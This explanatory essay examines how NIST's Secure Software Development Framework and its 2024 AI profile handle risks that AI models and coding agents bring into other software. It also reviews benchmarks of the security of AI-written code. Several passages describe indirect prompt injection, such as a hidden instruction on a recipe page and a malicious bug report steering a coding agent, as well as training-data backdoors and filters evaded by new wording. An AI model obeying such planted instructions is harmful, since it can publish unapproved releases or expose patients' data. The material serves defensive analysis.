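# Extending secure software development to the risks AI models bring into other software

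## Secure software development and the ways an AI model enters software

Secure software development is the part of software engineering that aims to keep attackers from misusing programs. It covers how people design, write, test, publish and repair software, and how they protect the tools and accounts they use to do so. AI models have made this work harder. A model is itself software, so it has to be built securely. Companies also use models to write other programs, to run the systems that publish those programs, and to answer users inside finished products. Most security guidance for AI covers building the model, but using a model can also cause problems in software that its developer never saw.

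### Vulnerabilities and the SSDF

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend, such as showing one customer's records to another. Many vulnerabilities are coding mistakes. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) also includes weaknesses that come from security settings, wrong assumptions about what to trust, and outdated risk analysis. For example, a program that carries out any request from the office network may contain no coding mistake, but if the company later opens that network to the internet, outsiders can send it requests too. Assumptions about trust matter a good deal for AI, because anyone who connects a model to a program has to decide how far the program should rely on the model's output.

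The SSDF is a set of practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It aims to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, limit the damage from those that remain, and correct root causes so that the same mistakes do not recur. Souppaya and colleagues advise developers to address security early, when repairs cost least. They describe the results to achieve, leave the choice of tools to the reader, and state that the SSDF is not a checklist.

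NIST sorts the practices into four groups. A small firm that sells appointment software to dental clinics can serve to illustrate them.

- *Prepare the Organization* covers people, processes and equipment. The firm sets up each developer's laptop so that its user can reach only the systems the work requires. This is least privilege: giving a person or program only the access its task needs. It does not prevent a break-in, but it limits what the intruder can reach afterwards.
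- *Protect the Software* means guarding code against tampering and unauthorized access. The firm keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that logs every change under the account of the person who made it, and lets only its own developers make changes.
- *Produce Well-Secured Software* concerns the code itself. A second developer reads each change before it joins the product.
- *Respond to Vulnerabilities* deals with flaws that remain after release. The firm publishes an address for reports of flaws, and when a report proves right it sends the clinics a fix and a notice explaining who needs it.

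These four groups look stable. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that NIST opened for comment in December 2025, keeps them all and adds practices on continual improvement and reliable updates. NIST's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as the final text after an update in April 2026.

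### One change, from a laptop to a clinic

Suppose a clinic complains that its appointment reminders go out an hour late. The complaint goes into the software firm's issue tracker, a shared list of faults and requests. A developer picks it up, finds that the program ignores daylight saving time, and decides to use a ready-made time-zone library instead of writing the rules by hand. Programmers call a borrowed component like this a dependency. Most programs have many dependencies, which have their own dependencies in turn. Together with outside tools and services, they make up the software supply chain. The developer downloads the library, changes a few lines of the reminder code and runs the tests, all on a laptop that also holds passwords and keys for other systems.

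The developer then sends the change to the repository for review. A colleague reads it, and a scanning program looks for known kinds of flaw. Once the colleague approves, an automated build pipeline fetches the code and its dependencies, turns them into a working program, tests the result and packages it. This pipeline is also known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). It needs powerful credentials because it publishes in the firm's name. Souppaya and colleagues suggest running builds in a dedicated, tightly controlled environment and minimizing direct human access to build services.

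At release, the firm adds a digital signature, which lets the clinics' computers check that nobody altered the package on the way. It should also keep provenance, a verifiable record of where each piece of the software came from and how the firm built it. That record can include a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a release. If somebody finds a flaw in the time-zone library next year, the firm can look up which releases include that library. But a component can have many security flaws even if its provenance record is complete and accurate. The clinics then install the update, and the program resumes sending reminders, now using real patients' data.

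A model can take part in nearly every step of this process. NIST's guide to its demonstration project on secure development and operations lists writing code, testing it, repairing vulnerabilities, producing documentation and coordinating workflows among the jobs that AI agents can help with. The guide also describes a shift from recommending actions to carrying out multi-step tasks. When an assistant proposes corrected reminder code, a developer still has to accept or reject it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes code and runs commands, with some independence from the person who started it. It can correct the code, install the library, run the tests and submit the change while the developer does something else.

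What can go wrong varies with the point of entry:

- **Writing the code.** A model's mistake enters the product the way a developer's own mistake would, and the same review can catch it.
- **Choosing dependencies.** The firm takes in a stranger's code on the model's recommendation. Installing a package can run that code at once, before any reviewer has looked at the change.
- **Reading bug reports.** The model takes in text from whoever can write to the tracker. For a public project that may be anyone.
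- **Running commands.** An agent often works with the access of the person or pipeline that started it, so an agent on the laptop may reach the same keys as the developer.
- **Answering users.** If the firm builds a model into the product to deal with patients' questions, outsiders write to it directly, with the clinic's records close by.

NIST wants people to check what AI tools produce and to review AI-assisted changes at a level comparable to human ones. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to find out where AI is in use, including inside third-party tools. This may not matter much for code, because a firm can review every change the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. Commands run by an agent are harder to review, because deleting a file or sending a message may leave no change in the repository for a colleague to read.

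### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software has a good defence against an old form of attack, in which hostile input alters a database command. Suppose a patient types a name into a form. A carelessly written program inserts the name directly into a database command, so a "name" that contains command words can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command with a blank where the name belongs, and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as part of the command.

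A language model receives instructions and data together, as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The sequence contains the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents, and the model computes its output from all of them. Developers mark which part came from whom, and they train models to give the operator's and the user's words more weight. But the model learns that preference from examples and applies it through the same calculation that interprets the text, so the markers do not guarantee that the preference will hold. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's profile of the SSDF for AI models, describes a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" as a challenge peculiar to the field, along with the use of plain language to operate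 the systems.

Part of the difficulty would remain even with perfect markers. A bug report that reads "set the clock to midnight, run the reminder test, and the error appears" contains instructions that a useful agent should follow. A ban on acting on text in documents would prevent much of the work that people want agents to do.

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model then follows them. The method is indirect because the person who wrote the instructions never addresses the model in a conversation. In a harmless example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe for leek soup. The site's owner has added an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for assistants to end their summary with a limerick about leeks. The user sees an ordinary recipe but gets a summary with a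 limerick at the end. The owner did this without stealing a password or breaking into a server. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, similarly observes that hidden prompts in reference documents work through what the system is supposed to do, which is to read the material it is given.

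Training can make a model follow planted instructions less often. But if a model followed only one in a thousand (an invented figure), an attacker who could make a thousand independent attempts would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). In the soup recipe example, success means an unwanted limerick, but with a coding agent that holds the firm's publishing key, it could mean a release that the firm never approved.

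### Who makes the model and who connects it

Several organizations are usually involved between a model's training and its effect on somebody's computer. In Booth and colleagues' terms, an AI model producer develops the model, an AI system producer builds software that uses it, and an AI system acquirer obtains a product or service that contains such software. If the dental firm puts another company's model into its appointment program, that company is the model producer, the firm is the system producer and the clinics are acquirers.

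One organization can hold more than one of these roles. When the firm's developers use a coding agent from an outside vendor, the firm is both an acquirer of the agent and a producer of the appointment software that the agent changes. Booth and colleagues expect the parties to share responsibility, and suggest an agreement that sets out who carries out each practice and how each party will vouch for its part. Without one, the model producer can easily assume that the firm restricts the agent's access, while the firm assumes that the model producer has made the agent safe to run unsupervised. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that having so many parties involved makes it hard to determine who was responsible for a failure.

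NIST's names for the roles contain "AI" because they date from 2024. Newer federal documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead, because President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with those terms in an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes, and that it gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay as they were for now. "SI" in a federal document therefore means any AI, including modest systems, whereas the technology industry generally uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical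 intellect beyond human abilities. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on agency websites in December 2026, sometimes on the same page.

### Faults in the model and faults in the connection

Some faults are in the model itself. An attacker who slips doctored examples into the training data can give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Every product that uses the model then inherits the backdoor. Developers guard against such faults with model-development controls, which are security measures applied to a model's data, training, weights (the numbers that determine its output), testing and release. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends, among other things, recording every dataset, the transformations it went through and any earlier model that the new one builds on. If someone later discovers tampering, the developer can use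 this record to trace which models it may have affected. Removing a backdoor can be expensive, and Google warns that it may require retraining the whole model.

Other faults lie in how the model is connected to other software. Suppose the dental firm's assistant can search the records of every patient in a clinic. A father asks when his daughter has her next appointment, and the assistant searches for her name and reports the appointment of another child with the same name. The model interpreted the question correctly and reported the search result accurately. The firm's mistake was to let the assistant search records outside the father's family. A few lines in the search code would correct this without retraining the model.

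A sound model can create a risk even by copying text faithfully. Suppose a patient's message contains some web code, and a receptionist asks the assistant to quote the message. If the firm's program puts the exact quotation on the page without first marking it as plain text, the receptionist's browser may run the code. Souppaya and colleagues already include the remedy in their examples of secure coding, which is to check all inputs and encode all outputs properly. The firm only has to treat the model's answer as it would text from a stranger. The model producer could hardly have tested for the problem, since it never saw the firm's page.

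Such measures are downstream controls, which people apply to the permissions, inputs, outputs, tools and surroundings of a model in use. The Coalition for Secure AI makes much the same distinction between "model generation" and "model integration and consumption".

Indirect prompt injection involves both the model and the software around it. The model may follow instructions planted in text it reads, and the resulting harm depends on what the software lets it reach. Better training lowers the odds that an agent obeys a malicious bug report. Taking away the agent's publishing key prevents it from publishing with that key even if it does obey. Where such a downstream control is available, it is the stronger protection because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

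Many downstream controls can fail to stop an attack. Applications often filter a model's input, using known patterns and rules of thumb to spot injected instructions, but new wording may get past them. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that a filter is one more component for an attacker to compromise. It also describes monitoring in which developers record the calls that a model's software normally makes to other parts of the system, then look for unexpected ones, such as a sudden attempt to open a network connection. This helps reveal an attack, but the alarm may come too late unless something also blocks the call.

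Least privilege can be hard to apply because someone must know in advance what access a task needs. The firm can list what a program that sends reminders needs in an afternoon. But if an agent is told to fix whatever is open in the issue tracker, nobody can say beforehand which files, packages and services it will need, and the easiest option is to give it all the access the developer has.

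## NIST's 2024 profile for AI models and what it left out

NIST adapted the SSDF to AI in SP 800-218A, which Booth and colleagues published in July 2024. It is a profile, NIST's word for a general framework with additions for one kind of use. Readers need the SSDF alongside it, because the profile keeps nearly all the original practices and mostly adds advice on applying them to AI models.

### The order behind the profile and its scope

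In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and for dual-use foundation models. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously endanger national security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical weapons.

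NIST held an online workshop in January 2024 and released a draft on 29 April. The draft was one of four under the order that NIST put out for comment together, with a deadline of 2 June (NIST, 2024). According to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024), the final text appeared on 26 July, the last of the 270 days the order allowed. That left NIST less than eight weeks to work through the comments.

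Booth and colleagues wrote the profile for model producers, system producers and system acquirers. It covers finding data for a model, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, and building it into other software. It does not cover deploying and operating AI systems, though its intended readership might suggest that it would. The only explanation it gives is that SSDF 1.1 and the executive order had the same limits.

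For the firm that sells appointment software to dental clinics, the profile covers connecting its patient assistant to the clinics' records, which is integration, but not running the assistant for real patients, which is operation. A coding agent is harder to place. When the firm's developers use one to fix the appointment reminders, they are using a model as a tool for making ordinary software, not making a model or building one into the product. The scope statement touches on that use only in a sentence about the resulting code.

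The body of the profile is a table of 48 tasks. Each has a priority, and most have notes on AI models. Booth and colleagues label these notes R for a recommendation (something an organization should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing) or N for background information. For example, PO.4.1.R1 is the first recommendation under task 4.1 in the group *Prepare the Organization*.

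The profile adds six tasks to the SSDF. Five concern a model's data or weights, and the sixth calls for monitoring in development environments. The profile adds nothing to ten of the existing tasks. Its notes appear in a column headed "Specific to AI Model Development", and few of them cover the work of a firm that builds someone else's model into a product, although that work is in scope.

### Why NIST has no separate rules for AI-written code

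The profile's practices do not distinguish AI-generated source code from human-written code. Booth and colleagues say this is because they assume that "all source code should be evaluated for vulnerabilities and other issues before use".

There are good reasons to apply the same rules to code written by people and by models. A flaw in the reminder program exposes the same patient records whether a developer or a model wrote the code, and a scanner can look for the same patterns in both cases. Separate rules would require firms to know which lines a model wrote, which is difficult once a developer has edited a suggestion or pasted it in from a chat window. They might also lead reviewers to check human-written code less carefully.

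The word "should" describes what organizations ought to do, but NIST's own tasks leave them room not to do it. Under PW.7.1, which has medium priority, each organization decides whether people should review its code, tools should analyse it, or both. Suppose a firm's developers write ten changes a day and a colleague reads each one. If agents raise the number to a hundred, the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each change. The assumption about what should happen is as sound as before, but it has become a less reliable guide to actual practice. Finding out how secure AI-written code is in practice takes experiments, and researchers have run a number of them.

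The assumption also applies only to source code, not to the commands an agent runs, which may leave a colleague nothing to evaluate.

Treating all code alike also causes a problem after release. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking where an AI model came from and how its producer built it (PS.3.2.R1), but not recording which code a model wrote. Suppose someone discovers that a popular model habitually writes a faulty password check. With such a record, a firm could start with the changes that model made instead of searching all its code. NIST already wants firms to keep a software bill of materials for third-party components for the same reason.

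### Tasks near the edge of the scope

Several of the profile's notes apply, at least in part, to a model that is already in use. Others stop at a point where one more line would have been useful. These are the notes that reach furthest:

| Note | Priority of the task | What organizations should do or consider |
|---|---|---|
| PO.4.1.R1 | Medium | Put guardrails and other controls in place throughout AI development, beyond the traditional software life cycle |
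| PW.1.1.C2 | High | Consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human |
| PW.5.1.R2 and R3 | High | Log, analyse and validate inputs and outputs, clean or drop bad ones, and encode them so that they cannot run as unauthorized code |
| RV.1.1.R1 | High | Log, monitor and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs for signs of trouble |
| RV.2.2.C1 | High | Consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and to carry on by other means |

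PO.4.1.R1 may not apply to a model in use at all, although it sounds like the broadest of the recommendations. Its full wording refers to the "AI development life cycle", which is longer than the ordinary one partly because it includes collecting data and training the model. So "beyond" could refer to those earlier stages as easily as to what happens after release. The recommendation does not name a guardrail or say who should build it, and a system producer could reasonably conclude that it was meant for somebody else.

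PW.1.1.C2 is more specific. It belongs to risk modelling, in which developers work out during design how an attacker might misuse their software. If the dental firm planned to let one agent read bug reports, write the fix and approve the release, someone applying this check should object to the last step. One weakness is that PW.1.1.C2 is a consideration, so a firm can think about it and then decline to follow it. Another is that it covers only significant security decisions, and many risky actions, such as an agent's choice of a time-zone library, do not look like security decisions.

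PW.5.1.R2 and R3 offer the most practical protection. R3 would have kept the web code in a patient's message from running in the receptionist's browser. R2 is harder to apply to planted instructions, because a malicious bug report may be ordinary English with nothing to encode, and whoever validates it has much the same trouble as the model in telling planted instructions from legitimate ones.

RV.1.1.R1 is hard to reconcile with the profile's exclusion of operation, because most of a model's inputs arrive after release. It also does not specify who should do the monitoring. If the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, both the vendor and the dental firm can log its inputs and outputs. If the firm downloads the model and runs it itself, the model producer cannot see them. A log of the model's output may show that an agent issued a command to delete old files but not which files were deleted,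 so the firm would also need records from the computer.

RV.2.2.C1 suits an organization that depends on a model in its daily work. A clinic that followed it would keep a receptionist who could answer the questions that the assistant normally handles. This helps even when the fault is one that nobody predicted, but it limits the damage only after someone notices the problem.

PO.5.2 is the clearest example of a task that doesn't go far enough. The task is to secure the computers that developers, testers and builders use, and the column for AI reads "No additions to SSDF 1.1". Coding agents run on these computers, often with access to the developer's passwords and keys. The SSDF's general advice still applies, so a firm that followed it would already limit each laptop's access to what its user needs. But the access a developer needs can be far too much for an agent that also reads text from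 strangers.

The neighbouring column of references does point to the problem. For PO.5.2, it cites a list by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, of the main weaknesses in language-model applications. Two of the cited entries cover prompt injection and "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it should have. Readers who look up the codes will find relevant advice, but Booth and colleagues did not turn any of it into a recommendation for developers' machines.

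Such advice could also go under PO.5.3, the new task on monitoring. The task includes raising alerts when activity involving an AI model in a development environment passes a risk threshold, which could cover a coding agent that starts reading password files. The accompanying examples are about parts of the environment that host models, weights or training data, so a firm that only uses a vendor's agent might not think they apply to it.

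PW.9.1, on secure default settings, also has no additions for AI. This omission matters for system producers because default settings determine whether an assistant has permission to search every patient's record from the start or only once a clinic asks for it.

### Changes between the draft and the final text

NIST (2024) lists more than twenty companies, groups and individuals that commented on the draft, including Google, OpenAI and IBM. Another commenter, OpenPolicy (2024), describes itself as a technology company that helps innovative businesses engage with policymakers. Its comment copies most of the draft's tasks to suggest new wording, so readers can also use it to see some of what NIST later changed.

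In the draft, PO.5.1.R1 read "Monitor, track, and limit resource usage and rates for AI model users". A rate limit caps how many requests someone can send in a given time. It slows down anyone trying one input after another to get past a model's defences, and it is most useful once a model has real users. In the final text, Booth and colleagues added the words "during model development", which made the line fit the profile's scope but removed a control that would have protected models in use.

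Other changes added to the draft. The final text includes adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave, among its examples for risk modelling. It also tells organizations to scan models they acquire for malicious content as well as vulnerabilities. Where the draft advised being prepared to return to an earlier model, the final text asks for criteria on when to stop using a model and when to return to a previous version. BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies, had asked NIST to revise that advice. BSA had also objected to the recommendations on tracing the origins of data, and the final text asks for this only when the origins are known. NIST was evidently willing to alter individual lines, but it did not extend the profile's scope to cover models in operation.

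### OpenPolicy's objection

OpenPolicy sent its comment on the last day of the consultation. It praised the draft but asked NIST to add broader strategies for managing risk, including for "risks introduced by such models to other software" and for other risks that outlast a model's development. It also said that putting models into larger software projects could amplify existing threats. This omission matters for coding agents because an agent may work as its producer intended and still make the software it changes less secure.

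Few of OpenPolicy's detailed proposals do much about that gap. The closest one would add "automated agents" to the list of threats for risk modelling under PW.1.1. A firm that followed it would have some reason to ask what its own agent could access. But the phrase could equally refer to an attacker's bots, and OpenPolicy did not explain it. The final text does not include the phrase.

OpenPolicy also suggested two downstream controls for models in use. Organizations would monitor in real time for private data leaking through a model's answers, and they would verify and monitor every component involved in running a language model. OpenPolicy offered both as general advice and did not write them as tasks that NIST could adopt.

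OpenPolicy uses most of the rest of its comment to ask for more automation. It rewrites about forty lines of the draft, usually by adding a phrase about tools or continuous updates. For example, it changes NIST's periodic audits of AI models to continuous ones, and it adds automated access controls and monitoring to NIST's advice that only authorized people and tools have access to stored code. These changes might improve security a little, but an automated audit would not reveal that a developer has given an agent the key for publishing releases, because it examines only the model.

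In its comment, OpenPolicy also proposed no additions where they would have helped most. It reproduced PO.5.2, including the blank entry for AI, but suggested no text to fill it, and it offered no new wording for the scope. At one point it described secure deployment and operation as the aim of SP 800-218A, although the final text expressly excludes both.

OpenPolicy had a commercial reason to favor automation. It named ten companies it works with, including HiddenLayer, Lasso, Cranium and Armis, and most of the ten sell security products or services. It credited these companies with developing many of the technologies that support the government's AI requirements. HiddenLayer sent NIST its own comment on the same day. These ties are a reason to be wary of forty edits that would mostly increase demand for security tools, though they don't make the objection about other software wrong.

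*Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* supported the objection and stated it more precisely. M3AAWG, an industry association with more than 200 member institutions, recommended further guidance on AI as a tool within the software life cycle, including the risks and how to reduce them. It called the management of AI coding tools an "important and timely" subject. It also pointed out that most organizations would never develop their own models and so would depend on outside suppliers. M3AAWG was content for NIST to address supply chains and coding tools in "this or another document".

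### Dividing the work between documents

The best defence of the narrow scope is that NIST did not have to solve every problem of AI security in one text. The order asked for a companion to a framework for developing software, and other publications already dealt with running software. Booth and colleagues list several, including NIST's general catalogue of security controls and its guide to supply-chain risk. On the day the profile came out, NIST also published a broader profile on the risks of generative AI. Miller counts more than 200 suggested actions in it, across twelve categories that include information security and the integration of components. Two weeks before the draft, the National Security Agency had released its own advice on strengthening the security of AI systems (Inside Government Contracts, *April 2024 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order,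 National Cybersecurity Strategy*, 2024).

Staying close to the SSDF also had advantages. A software firm that already follows the SSDF can use the AI notes without learning a new system. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told Miller that it was meaningful for NIST to adapt proven security practices to a new context instead of reinventing them.

A defender of leaving things out could add that a profile covering everything would give little useful guidance to anyone. Advice on protecting model weights matters to a team that trains models but not to a dental clinic, which has no weights to protect. If both had to search the same long document for the few lines that concern them, neither might bother. Stanley's *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, which discusses a later and broader draft, lends this argument some support. Stanley finds the draft's breadth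 appropriate for a document that should last, but argues that teams still need help working out what "good" means for a particular system. He proposes an extra layer that sorts generative AI into a small number of deployment types.

Other documents cover only part of what the profile left out. General controls do help, and a firm that applied ordinary access rules to its coding agent, as it would to any other program, would be much safer than one that let the agent inherit every permission. But general rules offer little help with problems specific to agents, such as the difficulty of listing in advance what access an open-ended task needs. One of the companion drafts from July 2024 did not address this either, since it advised developers of foundation models on preventing deliberate misuse.

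More specific guidance was slow to arrive. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the institute was still outlining controls for organizations that use AI to make predictions, such as when a machine will need maintenance. Two months later, NIST (2026) described best practices for monitoring deployed AI systems as "nascent". Companies and other groups were then sending NIST their views on agent security. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), their most frequent requests included a profile or set of controls specifically for agents, least privilege across agents' tools, and monitoring of agents at work with a way to undo their actions. The filings cited SP 800-218A, so the people who asked for more knew of the profile and considered it insufficient.

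Even a complete set of documents might have missed the coding agent. The company that makes the agent sees a developer's laptop as a place where customers operate the product, while the dental firm sees it as a place where development happens. A guide to model development could therefore leave the agent to a guide on operation, which might cover only finished products. The base SSDF does tell organizations to follow recommended security practices when they deploy and maintain development tools (PO.3.2), which include agents. But the profile adds little to that task for a firm that has no model. One of its two recommendations covers automating the protection of model development. The other, to verify the security of toolchains as often as the risk warrants, does apply to such a firm, but it does not mention agents or what they can access.

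Concern about length is a good reason not to add a whole chapter on running AI systems, but a weak reason to leave PO.5.2 blank. A recommendation there to limit what coding agents on developers' machines can read, run and send would have added one line to a table of 48 tasks. Organizations without coding agents could have skipped it, since the profile lets them omit whatever does not apply. The notes on monitoring inputs and on being ready to stop using a model already deal with models in use, so the recommendation would not have crossed a clear boundary in the profile's scope.

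The omission may be due more to timing than to principle. In July 2024, most AI coding tools still suggested code for a developer to accept or reject, so a rule that someone should evaluate all code was nearly enough for them. The rule became less adequate as agents began to run commands themselves.

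## Experiments on the security of code written by AI

NIST's 2024 profile for AI models relies on someone evaluating all source code before use. Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws models write and how many of them reviewers catch. Researchers have counted the flaws many times but have much less evidence about how well reviewers catch them.

Experiments on code written by AI measure three things that are easy to confuse. Some measure how often a program does what the user asked, and others measure how often it does that and also withstands attack. A few track flaws in released software, which may already have been reviewed. The differences matter because ordinary tests mostly imitate honest users. A clinic's booking page can work for every patient who uses it normally and still show one patient's record to another who changes a number in the web address.

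In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as a developer typed. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. In a later experiment by Perry and colleagues at Stanford, participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The models in both studies are now obsolete, and the tasks were much smaller than the ones people give to coding agents today.

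### Code that works and code that is also secure

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer users' requests. The 392 tasks covered 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The researchers ran every program in isolation, checked that it worked, and then attacked it with exploits written by security experts. A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that resists every exploit may still have a flaw that nobody tried to exploit, so the true share of secure programs may be lower than the measured one but not higher. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60 percent. o3-mini had the highest share of programs that worked and resisted every exploit, at 35 percent. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of each model's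 working programs.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on adding features to existing software, which is much of what programmers do. (In "vibe coding", people describe what they want and accept the result with little review.) From open-source Python projects, Zhao and colleagues collected 186 features that human programmers had written with a security flaw and someone had later fixed. They deleted each feature, gave an agent a description that did not mention security, and ran separate tests of whether the agent's version worked and whether it was secure. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on function, with 57 percent of its solutions working in one setup. No combination of model and agent software produced solutions that were both working and secure more than 12.9 percent of the time.

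In one of the failures, the task was to write the password check in Django, a popular web framework. The secure version runs a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every refusal takes about the same time. The agent's code left out the calculation and refused immediately, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist. To catch this, a reviewer would have to notice the absence of a step that looks pointless to anyone who does not know the attack.

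Agents have since become much better at writing code that works. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested six of them on 450 tasks built from 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing whole files and rebuilding part of the project. The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that was also secure, at 25.1 percent, and the other five ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent.

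The improvement is easier to judge on tasks that stayed roughly the same. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* uses the collection by Zhao and colleagues to rank commercial agents. By April 2026, the best result was 84.9 percent for working code and 24 percent for secure code. Both had risen a good deal, but more than two thirds of the leading agent's working solutions were still insecure. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has some reason to publish alarming figures. However, an error it reported in *Recall not reasoning* had made an agent look better than it was. The scoring program counted how many tests had failed without checking which ones, so it accepted a solution that had failed the one test for the security flaw.

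*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a very different result. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 5.5, tried 48 tasks five times each. Its code worked in 94.2 percent of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7 percent.

| Source | Tasks | Best share working | Best share working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | 392 backends | 60% | 35% |
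| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features that people had once got wrong | 57% | 12.9% |
| Endor Labs | The same collection, with newer agents | 84.9% | 24% |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from 150 known vulnerabilities | 91.3% | 25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | 48 tasks, one agent | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, since Sonnet 5.5 is unlikely to be that much more careful. Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by difficulty and drew the hardest in each language, and Zhao and colleagues only used features that someone had already implemented insecurely. Their results show how often an agent writes vulnerable code on tasks known to carry that risk, but not how often such risks come up in ordinary programming, so the 25 percent doesn't mean that three quarters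 of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

It is also hard to say whether people would do better. The original programmers would score zero on the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, but only because the researchers chose tasks that those programmers had failed. A fair comparison would give the same descriptions to agents and to programmers who had never seen the fix, and none of the benchmarks in the table does this. Perry and colleagues compared people with and without an assistant, but their result may not hold for agents that write whole features. The benchmarks therefore support the claim that working AI-written code is often insecure, which is enough to justify reviewing it, but not the claim that it is less secure than human code.

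### The flaws that agents miss

Agents avoid some kinds of flaw far more often than others. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the six agents together wrote working and secure code for 34.3 percent of the tasks about memory safety, which involve preventing a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. They did so for only 0.7 percent of the tasks about information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that good programmers routinely check the limits of memory, whereas rules about who may see what depend on how people will use the software. The dental firm's developers, for example, know that a father should see only his own family's appointments, but an agent has to guess this if nobody includes it in the request.

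Tests that an agent writes for itself don't necessarily make its code more secure. One agent, Kimi K3, had to rebuild a feature for importing files. It wrote 33 checks, and found and fixed a problem with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a function that lets the file's author choose what kinds of object the program creates. Two other agents used the safe version of the same function.

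Reminding the agent to write secure code helps more. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, two others gained more than 15 percentage points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained about one. The reminder did little to prevent information exposure. Other researchers saw smaller gains. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, its share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. In the experiment with Sonnet 5.5, asking for security made the code safer, but less of it worked, so the combined score rose by just over one point. A firm loses little by adding such a sentence to every request, but it would still need someone to check the result.

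Agents are also more likely to write insecure code when similar code in the project is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 tasks that asked an agent to rewrite a piece of code removed from a real C or C++ project. The agent did each task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time when the similar code was secure and 42 percent when it was not. The average difference across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

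The effect was much weaker when the agents did not need the existing code. Sun and colleagues also had three agents write new web applications in a folder that already held unrelated ones. On average, the share of new programs that worked and were secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Telling the agents to follow the existing style strengthened both effects. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but did not close it.

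Copied flaws are hard for reviewers to spot because reviewers often judge a change partly by whether it fits the rest of the project, and a missing check does not stand out if the neighbouring files lack it too. Each copy also gives the next agent another bad example. People copy code as well, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether they do so more or less carefully than agents, but an agent can make many more copies in a week. The results suggest that repairing known flaws before letting agents work on a project would be a fairly easy precaution.

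### Flaws that reach released software

Benchmarks test code as the agent submits it, so they don't show which vulnerabilities get past review and into published software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for these vulnerabilities in public security advisories. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the group scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. It rated 43 of them high or critical.

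Vibe Security Radar starts with the change that repaired a flaw and traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author, and uses a language model to judge whether that change caused the flaw. This works only if the tool left a signature and the repair is public, so it misses code that a developer pasted in from a chat window and everything in closed products. Only 24 percent of the advisories came with a fix that the researchers could trace.

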